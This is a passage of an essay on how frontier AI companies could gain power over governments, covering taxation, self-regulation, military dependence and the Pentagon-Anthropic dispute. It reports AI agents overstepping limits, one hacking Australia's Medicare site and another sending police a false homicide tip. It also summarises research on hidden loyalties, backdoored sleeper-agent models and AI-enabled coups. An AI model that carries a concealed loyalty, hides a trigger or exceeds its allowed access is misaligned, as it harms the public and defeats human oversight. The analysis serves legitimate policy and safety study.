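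Governments may also be lenient with companies that their budgets depend on. In the high case, the 21% federal corporate tax would raise about $1 trillion a year from one developer, equal to a fifth of current federal revenue. A president would be wary of doing anything that might shrink that payment or move it abroad.

Ireland shows how dependence on a few companies can affect a government. Ten companies pay more than half of its corporation tax. When the European Commission ordered Apple in 2016 to pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes, the Irish government went to court to avoid receiving the money, because it wanted to remain attractive to companies like Apple. It lost in 2024. The United States is much harder for a company to leave, but Amodei describes an early form of the same problem there in his essay. He argues that data centres already contribute so much to American growth that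 the government's political interests have become tied to technology companies' financial interests.

AI companies can also influence what people believe. Many of the roughly one billion people who use ChatGPT ask it about the news, the law and whom to believe. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and it appears that one person inside the company had altered what the chatbot told everyone. Users noticed within hours because the result was absurd. A slight preference for one party's arguments on tax would be much harder to detect, though users could still compare several companies' models.

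Companies also have information about their systems that governments need. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, by writing to a public mailbox. Days later, it published a list of incidents that left this one out. A government can't respond to an intrusion it hasn't heard about, so the rules for reporting incidents are unusually important, and the companies are now trying to write them.

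### The companies' own rules

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company agreed to put controls on its models' abilities and behaviour, give a team the job of preventing unintended hacking, hire an independent auditor and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

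Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said, "It's almost like a constitution," according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. A constitution usually provides for courts, but nobody announced any means of enforcing this agreement, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives the audit reports. Trump did suggest that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

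Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised to. The accord leaves room for making the steps law later. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions open. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that the public should put so much faith in self-policing.

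The commitment gives the companies little power over anyone else, since it applies only to those who signed. The events before it are better evidence of their influence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted a standards body with federal oversight, and the White House had drafted an executive order to create one. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which cites reporting by The Information, the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

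Two chief executives seem to have helped block a public regulator that three of their largest competitors and customers had asked for. They may have had little persuading to do, because Trump opposes new AI legislation and the draft lacked support within his administration. The episode also shows that AI companies often have no single political aim. They cancel out some of one another's influence, as they did in the New York primary.

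Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up an AI standards body without the government. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. According to 李, it would set the thresholds that determine which models need evaluation, support outside testing before release, decide how developers report accidents, and certify auditors.

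Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modelling their planned AI standards body on FINRA, the organization through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. American law requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or ban them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves most of its rules. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI body would have no government oversight and that its founders have not set out any powers of enforcement.

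A voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice. If insurers, banks or government departments bought only from certified developers, a company that had no part in writing the standard would have to meet it or lose those customers. 李 reports concern that the body could become a barrier to competitors, especially makers of open models. The founders expect to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first evaluations, but the standards would apply to a developer once its models crossed the threshold. If certification cost $20 million a year, Google could easily afford it, but a small developer might not be able to. Setting the standard would therefore give power over other companies, though that power would depend on customers requiring certification.

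The government has also shown that it can take authority back. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force then required companies to report such incidents and repair any harm, three weeks after Trump had praised self-policing. The Force announced: "This notification and remediation process is not optional." The companies are making rules where the government chose not to, and they have no means of stopping it from intervening.

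### Who controls the companies

If a developer did gain this kind of power, a small number of people would decide how to use it. Anthropic's company documents divide that decision between trustees and founders. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board and have no financial interest in the company. The seven founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

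Suppose the founders wanted to sell a dangerous model and the trustees objected. The trustees could replace most of the board, and the new directors could dismiss Amodei. The founders couldn't vote to prevent this, because their shares don't count in the election of the trust's directors. Ordinary shareholders couldn't settle the dispute either, because the founders can outvote all of them combined. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

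The trustees' power is untested, and OpenAI's history suggests that such power may be weak in practice. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him, but the company's value depended on employees who could leave.

OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has since had the right to appoint and remove the directors of the company that runs the business. The foundation owned about 26% of the company at the time of the change, slightly less than Microsoft. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Meta has no such body, and Zuckerberg controls the company personally because he holds a majority of the votes.

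Outsiders have even less say. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as its shareholders' profits. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting this duty. Someone who loses a job to Claude has no vote in the company and cannot bring such a suit.

In an essay passage reproduced on the personal blog *soup of numbers and operations*, Amodei praises Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie for their sense of obligation to society and argues that AI's leaders "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power". He and his cofounders have pledged 80% of their wealth and given up some power through the trust. But the founders' special share carries votes and no claim on profits, so donating their fortunes would not by itself reduce their control.

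### Why governments might need their citizens less

Elected governments can overrule companies as long as they have a reason to side with voters. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could weaken that reason. They start from the "resource curse", the tendency of many oil-rich states to neglect their people.

A state without oil depends on taxes, mostly from people's work. It gains when its citizens are healthy, educated and willing to pay, so it has a selfish reason to build schools and listen to complaints. A state that lives on oil needs only the wells, a few thousand workers and an army to guard them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have an effect similar to oil's. If data centres do most of the work, a government can fund itself by taxing their owners, and spending on ordinary people stops paying for itself.

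*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond taxes. Governments also need people as officials and soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers. This dependence has kept large institutions roughly in line with human interests, even when the people running them didn't care much about anyone else. As AI takes over each role, the institutions can drift away from what people want without anyone planning it or seizing power. Companies with more money would also lobby for rules that speed up automation, which would bring them still more money.

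Drago and Laine worry mainly about a powerful few who no longer need everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think those few might eventually lose control too, because companies that leave decisions to AI would outcompete those whose owners insist on making the decisions themselves. An AI developer's founders might then be rich but have little say over what their company does.

Strikes are the clearest example of how this bargaining power works. If dockworkers stop work, ships wait and the port's owners lose money every hour, so the owners negotiate. If machines unload the ships, a dockworkers' strike no longer puts that pressure on the owners. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* argues that boycotts and votes also depend on human labour being scarce. Amodei accepts the general concern in his essay. He writes that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for the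 population as a whole, and he worries that this support has already begun to weaken.

The argument is convincing about strikes but much less so about votes. Retired people do little paid work and receive far more from governments than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote. Drago and Laine could answer that workers still fund pensions, and that no democracy has operated with most of its adults idle.

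The evidence from oil states is also inconclusive. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has stayed one. Venezuela was a democracy for four decades while relying largely on oil, until its elected government dismantled the constraints on its own power. Oil wealth seems to make it easier to rule without consent, but strong institutions can survive it. Norwegians also continued to work and pay taxes, so even Norway doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' labor or taxes.

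### Replacing bargaining power with shares, taxes and votes

Making people owners of AI companies is one way to give them a claim on AI's profits that doesn't depend on having a job. VandeHei and Allen describe three proposals from the companies. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a fund for the public good, which would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. Musk has promised every American child a share of SpaceX, at a total cost of about $10.5 billion. Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a national fund that could pay dividends to citizens, as Alaska does with its oil money.

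These stakes would pay little compared with the incomes they would have to replace. In the high case, 5% of the developer's profit comes to about $715 a year for each of the 340 million people in the United States, while the wages that AI replaced would have been about $26,000 per person. The public would have to own about 90% of the company to make up half of that loss from this company alone.

Buying Anthropic's ordinary shares also brings little influence, because the founders can outvote all the ordinary shareholders together. If a company set up a fund with $100 billion to give away, someone would have to decide what counts as the public good, and the fund would be another source of influence over universities, charities and cities. If the US government owned part of OpenAI, every rule that cut the company's profits would cost the government money.

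The federal government could recover the tax revenue it lost to automation if the resulting profits remained taxable in the United States. Federal taxes take roughly a fifth of what Americans earn from work, so if AI replaced wages worth 30% of GDP, the government would lose revenue worth about 6% of GDP. If all of that 30% became profit for companies in the United States, the 21% corporate tax would raise about the same amount.

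The tax burden would shift from about 160 million workers, who can't coordinate a threat to stop earning, to a handful of companies, which can easily threaten to stop investing. The government would have plenty of money and a reason to please the few companies that supplied it, as Ireland did. Data centres, however, are harder to move than Apple's patents. In his essay, Amodei supports progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular, and warns other billionaires that if they resist a well-designed tax, they will eventually get a badly designed one.

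Only voters can make such taxes last, and the industry showed little sign of controlling voters in 2026. Stan reports that on the night Graham lost in South Carolina, voters around the country rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area.

*How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy* (Kurz, 2024) describes how Americans turned against the monopolies of Rockefeller's day and elected reformers who enforced competition law. The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, even though the company had far more money than its opponents. But both Standard Oil and the government needed workers, which may limit how well this precedent applies to AI companies.

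Voters have the most influence on issues they notice. Data centres are huge and use a great deal of electricity, and people know whether they want one nearby. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper found in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on technical subjects that the public ignores and often loses once the public pays attention. The qualifications of AI auditors get very little public attention, so a company could lose every ballot measure on data centres and still write the rules for testing its own models.

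Votes also count only if officials, police and soldiers carry out what the winners decide. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Those soldiers had a kind of bargaining power that would disappear if machines did their jobs.

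## What happens when governments depend on an AI company for security

A government that replaces soldiers and analysts with machines needs those people less, but it may need the machines' supplier more. This depends largely on what it buys. An army can keep firing its rifles after the manufacturer closes or changes its mind about supplying them, but an AI model usually runs in a data centre and reaches its users over a network, so the supplier can alter, limit or switch it off long after the sale.

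Ukraine faced this problem in 2022 with Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Its army relied on thousands of Starlink terminals at the front, but SpaceX decided where they worked. When Ukraine asked for coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea to attack the Russian fleet, Musk refused.

A rough measure of dependence is

supplier's leverage = harm per month without the system × months needed to replace it

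If losing an AI system would do $2 billion of damage a month and replacing it would take six months, a government would give up as much as $12 billion to avoid a cut-off. If it had already tested a rival system and could switch in two weeks, that figure would fall to $1 billion. For most of the thousands of companies that governments buy from, the monthly damage would be small, the replacement time would be short, or both.

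### AI in American military targeting

The US military finds many of its targets with the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. Maven combines information from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports. In the US-Israeli attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, reports 13,500 American strikes, almost all supported by Maven.

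A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Several teams can work at once, and planners had probably prepared many targets beforehand, so the average isn't a measure of how long anyone spent checking each target. But the military would struggle to keep up that pace if Maven stopped working.

The Pentagon's reliance on Maven is growing. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command already used the system by March, when the Pentagon decided to make it a permanent programme with stable funding. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). As the military retires older systems, it has fewer to fall back on.

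Most of this dependence is on Palantir, which is not a frontier developer. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists generative AI as only one of Maven's functions, alongside managing targets, planning operations and detecting objects in images. A government agency has overseen production of the image-recognition models. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI supplies a component that the Pentagon can in principle replace.

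In March, a dispute over limits on military use led the Pentagon to ban Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon objected to a supplier that could "insert itself into the chain of command". At the time, American forces were using Anthropic's tools in operations in Iran, and officials expected to need more than a month just to begin replacing them (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

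Some users delayed replacing Claude, hoping the dispute would end. One contractor told Air Force Times that Claude was the best model available and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers. A researcher interviewed by Scientific American said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months. She also worried that staff who had learned to spot Claude's typical errors would keep looking for those and miss the different errors its replacement made.

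By 1 September the Pentagon was giving three million military and civilian staff access to ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). So replacing Anthropic for general use was feasible but took roughly half a year, which is slow for an army at war. Replacing a model inside a targeting system is probably harder than giving office staff a new chatbot.

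Losing such a system may also do less harm than the number of strikes suggests. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Nine months after the attack began, Iran was still hitting American forces in the region. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) argues that AI has not reduced the need for human judgement in war.

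### Who may use a model that can hack

Anthropic has had more direct influence over computer security, because it chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from general release in April. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

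In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will eventually need such tools. The first 200 participants were at most about one in a thousand of that number. Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus, but organisations could not buy a place in the project.

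Governments also needed Anthropic's permission to use Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using it in April despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Britain's equivalent agency had access through the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). CISA, the American agency that protects civilian networks, got full access only in June, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Anthropic may not have been responsible for that delay, since CISA was also waiting for White House guidance.

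Later that month, the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's export of the newer Mythos 5, which also cut off parts of the government's own NSA from the model. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites an official who said the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had been using Mythos through Anthropic's programme. Another person said the NSA might still have access to earlier versions under prior arrangements.

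Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The official said Warner had misunderstood an account of a red-team exercise. An authorised test on internal networks is weaker evidence of what the model could do to a foreign army's defences, because an attacker would first have to get into the army's networks.

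Anthropic's control also didn't last long. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5, weeks after Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found the two about equally good at hacking. In a later round of tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Ten attempts are too few to show which is better, because two equally good models could differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such tests. Mythos also completed an attack on a second network, which no model had done before. Both networks were small and undefended, and the attacks started from inside them.

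Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026) reports that OpenAI criticised limiting such tools to "a very small group of approved partners". But OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for defenders of critical infrastructure. In October Anthropic opened its programme to applications from security professionals, with three levels of access. Private companies still decide who qualifies, but an organisation that one of them rejects can now apply to the other.

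### When only the leading company could provide a defence

Cotra thinks this choice could disappear. She observes that police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. If criminals use AI to commit fraud faster than people can follow, auditors will need AI to detect it. If intelligent drones can find and kill anyone, police may need drones and AI surveillance to stop them. Eventually every army would depend on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run armies.

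That makes governments dependent on AI, but not yet on one company. They would depend on one company only if its capability lead were so large that police and soldiers had to buy protection from it. Cotra thinks faster AI research could create such a lead.

This last step may not hold, because a defender has to match its attackers, not necessarily the leading company. If the leader sells its best model to everyone, criminals will have it and defenders will need it too. If it sells only to trusted defenders, as Anthropic tried to do, most criminals will have something weaker, and a weaker defence may be enough. The leader's model would then be a threat mainly if someone stole it, or if the company misused it or lost control of it.

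Software defenders also have some advantages, because they have the source code, can run a cheaper model on it for longer, and remove a flaw for good when they repair it. But an attacker needs only one flaw that everyone else missed, and Anthropic says checking and repairing flaws is now slower than finding them. Drones are closer to Cotra's scenario, because a defence that fails against a faster drone will keep failing against it.

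A second supplier of equal quality would greatly reduce the leader's leverage, from $12 billion to $1 billion in the earlier example. If no replacement were possible, the number of months in the formula would have no limit. A government with two suppliers could also use each company's model to check the other's for hidden instructions or weaknesses. But the government would have to install and test the second system before a crisis, as the Pentagon's experience in March suggests.

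Two suppliers are less independent if they rent the same data centres, because one failure could stop both. Their models might also share faults. Cotra points out that developers are likely to train their systems in similar ways. She fears that the AI systems of opposing armies could cooperate against both governments. She adds that a closer race would leave each developer less time to make its systems safe, and that governments would find it hard to keep several companies equally advanced.

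### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

Cotra also worries about whom these systems would obey. She writes that if a developer trained them to follow its chief executive over the normal chain of command, foreign double agents might as well be running the government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines how a few people could seize power in this way.

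A coup has always needed soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders, and technicians to keep the power and telephones working. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) argues that most officers want to end up on the winning side, so they wait to see what the others do. Plotters therefore rush to capture the broadcaster and announce that they have already won. If AI did the work of the soldiers, officials and technicians, plotters would have far fewer people to convince.

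AI could do a very large number of jobs. The "powerful AI" that Amodei describes in his January essay would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and its developer could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Even one million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people, roughly three times the US federal government's civilian employees and active troops combined.

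Davidson and colleagues focus on loyalty because numbers alone would not give anyone control. A head of state could openly order an army to use AI systems that obey him personally. A company's leaders, or a few of its engineers, could also hide a loyalty to themselves in a model the company sells to the government. The model would behave normally until it had a good opportunity to act on that loyalty. If AI did most of the work of building new models, the model could pass its loyalty on to its successors without any person noticing.

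Even honest systems could help plotters if only a few people had access to the best ones. A chief executive might use an unreleased model to plan a takeover, find weaknesses in military networks and design weapons, while courts and legislators had only older models to advise them. Company leaders are well placed to build a hidden loyalty into a model or keep a model to themselves, but a head of state already commands the army. Davidson and colleagues therefore also consider the danger that a head of state could stage a coup, possibly with a company's help.

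### Detection, rival systems and armies

Plotters who gave a model a secret loyalty would have to hide it from their own staff and from anyone who tested the model. Experiments suggest that finding such a loyalty is possible but difficult. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

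In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team, which could only ask the model questions, did not. A government that buys access to a model over a network usually has only the fourth team's level of access.

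Replacing soldiers with AI systems could make a coup harder if the systems were trustworthy and came from several suppliers. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's systems, a hidden loyalty in one company's model would leave the other two-thirds unaffected. In a human army, having two-thirds unaffected might not be enough to stop a coup, since many succeed with a small part of the army while the rest stands aside. But machines trained to obey the law would not stand aside out of fear or ambition.

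Today the simplest obstacle to an AI company overpowering a government is physical force. The United States has about 1.3 million active troops, while frontier developers have none. Data centres are large buildings at known addresses, which police can enter and electricity companies can disconnect. Even if a company's model disabled the government's communications for a day, the company would still have to control the country afterwards. This protection would weaken if the troops, police and power stations relied on the company's own systems. An AI company's access to weapons and command networks is therefore a better measure of the danger than its revenue.

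To seize power, a company would need a large lead, access to physical force, a plan that nobody discovered and a government that reacted too late. If each condition had a one-in-three chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be one in 81. But the conditions are not independent, because a large lead would also make it easier to hide a plan and act before anyone responded. The real chance could therefore be higher, and nobody has good evidence for any of the four numbers.

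### Bremmer's technopolar world

Companies may take over some of what governments do without a coup. The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies already exercise a kind of sovereignty over the digital world, because they write its rules and decide who may take part. He argued that this lets them shape international politics alongside states. SpaceX's decision about Crimea and Anthropic's list of Mythos users both fit this description.

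Stephen Walt, another political scientist, replied in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) that states still have the territory and armed force that companies lack. China had shown its power over companies in November 2020, when its financial regulators stopped the record share sale of Jack Ma's company Ant Group days after he criticised them. Bremmer is right that companies make some decisions that governments used to make, but they can do so only while a government with power over them allows it. Bremmer's *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025) gave more weight to the merging of corporate and state power.

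### The East India Company

The East India Company had territory and an army. Elizabeth I chartered it on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Later royal charters allowed it to raise troops, wage war, coin money and run courts. It remained mainly a trading business for its first century and a half.

That changed after the Company won battles at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. Robert Clive, who led the Company in Bengal, expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year, roughly a sixth of the British government's income. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate is just over 1% of what the US federal government collects. By the early 1800s the Company had an army of about 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

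The British government took a share of the East India Company's money before it took much control of the Company. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year. Then a severe famine struck Bengal, military costs rose, and the expected surplus did not appear. By 1772 the Company could not pay its debts and asked the government to rescue it.

Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general and a council of four in Bengal. The Act also required the Company's directors to show ministers their correspondence from India. The arrangement worked badly because the councillors could outvote the governor-general, Warren Hastings, and three of them opposed him for years. Ministers could do little about it, since a letter from London took about six months to arrive.

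Pitt's India Act of 1784 gave the government much firmer control of the East India Company. A board of up to six privy councillors, including a secretary of state and the chancellor, could read the Company's papers on war, taxes and administration, and give the directors orders. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments. The Act also declared that further conquest in India was against the nation's wishes, but the Company kept expanding, annexing Sindh in 1843 and Punjab in 1849. Governors-general whom ministers had approved started several of the wars, so the Company was not simply disobeying.

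In an Act of 1833, Parliament ended the Company's remaining trade and left it to govern India for the Crown, while its shareholders received a fixed dividend from Indian taxes. After the uprising of 1857, the Government of India Act transferred the Company's powers to the Crown on 1 November 1858. This full takeover came 85 years after Parliament's first serious attempt to regulate the Company.

Modern governments share some of the difficulties Parliament had with the East India Company. They rely on AI companies for information about what the companies' systems are doing, and they benefit from the companies' success, which makes them slower to intervene. Parliament acted in 1773, when the East India Company needed money, and an AI developer with enormous computing commitments could also need a rescue.

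The East India Company ruled millions of people in Bengal, who had no votes in Parliament, but it never ruled Britain. An American AI developer could likewise gain far more leverage over countries that depend on its models than over Washington. Those countries would also have to worry about the American government, as British officials discovered when the United States restricted access to Anthropic's models in June.

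The comparison with the East India Company fails on the source of its power, a charter that gave it a legal monopoly and permission to fight. No government has given a frontier AI developer either, and the leading developer has several competitors close behind. Distance also protected the Company, whereas American officials can reach a developer's executives and many of its data centres within hours. If AI progress accelerates, however, officials may have less time to decide than Britain did, and could not take 85 years to experiment with boards and councils.

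The Company also depended on its soldiers in a way the owner of an automated army would not. The uprising of 1857 began in its own army, where Indian soldiers had refused rifle cartridges they believed contained beef and pork fat. Within weeks the Company had lost control of much of northern India.

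## How governments can restrain or take over AI companies

An American AI developer relies on its government for courts and soldiers, whereas the East India Company had its own. The government also controls other things the developer needs.

| What the state controls | What it could do to a developer | How fast this would work | What it would cost the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Stop buying, or forbid its contractors to use the product | Days to order, months to carry out | Loss of a useful product |
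| Export permission | Require a licence for foreign users | Hours | Foreign customers' trust in American suppliers |
| Chips | Limit sales of new chips | Months or years | Slower progress at home |
| Electricity | Refuse new connections or cut existing ones | Years for a refusal, minutes for a cut | Harm to everyone else who uses the data centre |
| Courts | Fine the company or prosecute its executives | Months or years | The risk of losing |
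| Territory | Refuse permission to build or operate | Months or years | Lost jobs, taxes and investment |
| Physical force | Enter buildings and seize equipment | Hours | Frightened investors, and a political fight if the law is unclear |

Limits on chips and new power connections work slowly because a developer's existing machines keep running. If AI chips last one to three years, as Kshirsagar estimates, a developer that couldn't buy new ones would fall behind over that period. A government could cut the power to a data centre in minutes, but this might also shut down software that banks and hospitals run in the same building.

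Most of these powers are better for stopping a company than for making it do something. Police who seize a company's servers still can't make its researchers train a better model. A government that wants to use an AI system as well as control it has a harder task, as the Pentagon found in 2026.

### The Pentagon's attempt to change Anthropic's terms

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history, mostly from undisputed facts, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary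 Judgment* (2026).

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government. Alternatively, he might force it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because they treat the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

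Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing, work for the military. If Hegseth had enforced the order literally, Anthropic could have lost most of its computing within days.

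Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. His chief negotiator, Emil Michael, had just called Anthropic "hostile" in an official memo. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed the company to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
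|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the designation | 8 April: judges leave it in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
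| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government in public. She also found that Section 3252 did not cover an honest supplier and gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott the company. The Pentagon had at first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. It dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it can't see, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

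That argument succeeded in Washington. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The Pentagon must keep installing new versions, and Anthropic decides how each one behaves. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably meant well, but held that its motives did not matter under the 2018 law. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

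The rulings are compatible because the 2018 law is broader, but the judges read the government's motives differently. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could exclude almost any developer that keeps the right to decide how its next model behaves. Anthropic made this objection on 13 October, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned three major rulings that favoured the president since 2018. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

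For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in work done for the department, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Other agencies can still use Claude, and military contractors can use it in their other work.

### Who had the upper hand

Anthropic kept its two limits, and the Pentagon found other suppliers. Neither got the contract it wanted.

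Losing the contract hardly hurt Anthropic, because it was worth at most $100 million a year, which the company now takes in about every 13 hours. The wider ban was much more serious. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company told Lin that the full ban would eliminate at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients and cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions. These figures come from a party to the lawsuit, however, and investors still bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares in November.

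That sale shows that a developer with many other customers can survive the loss of military work. It doesn't show that Anthropic could have survived Hegseth's boycott, because Judge Lin had blocked the boycott since March. Anthropic kept its computing suppliers because a judge from another branch of the same government intervened, not because of its wealth.

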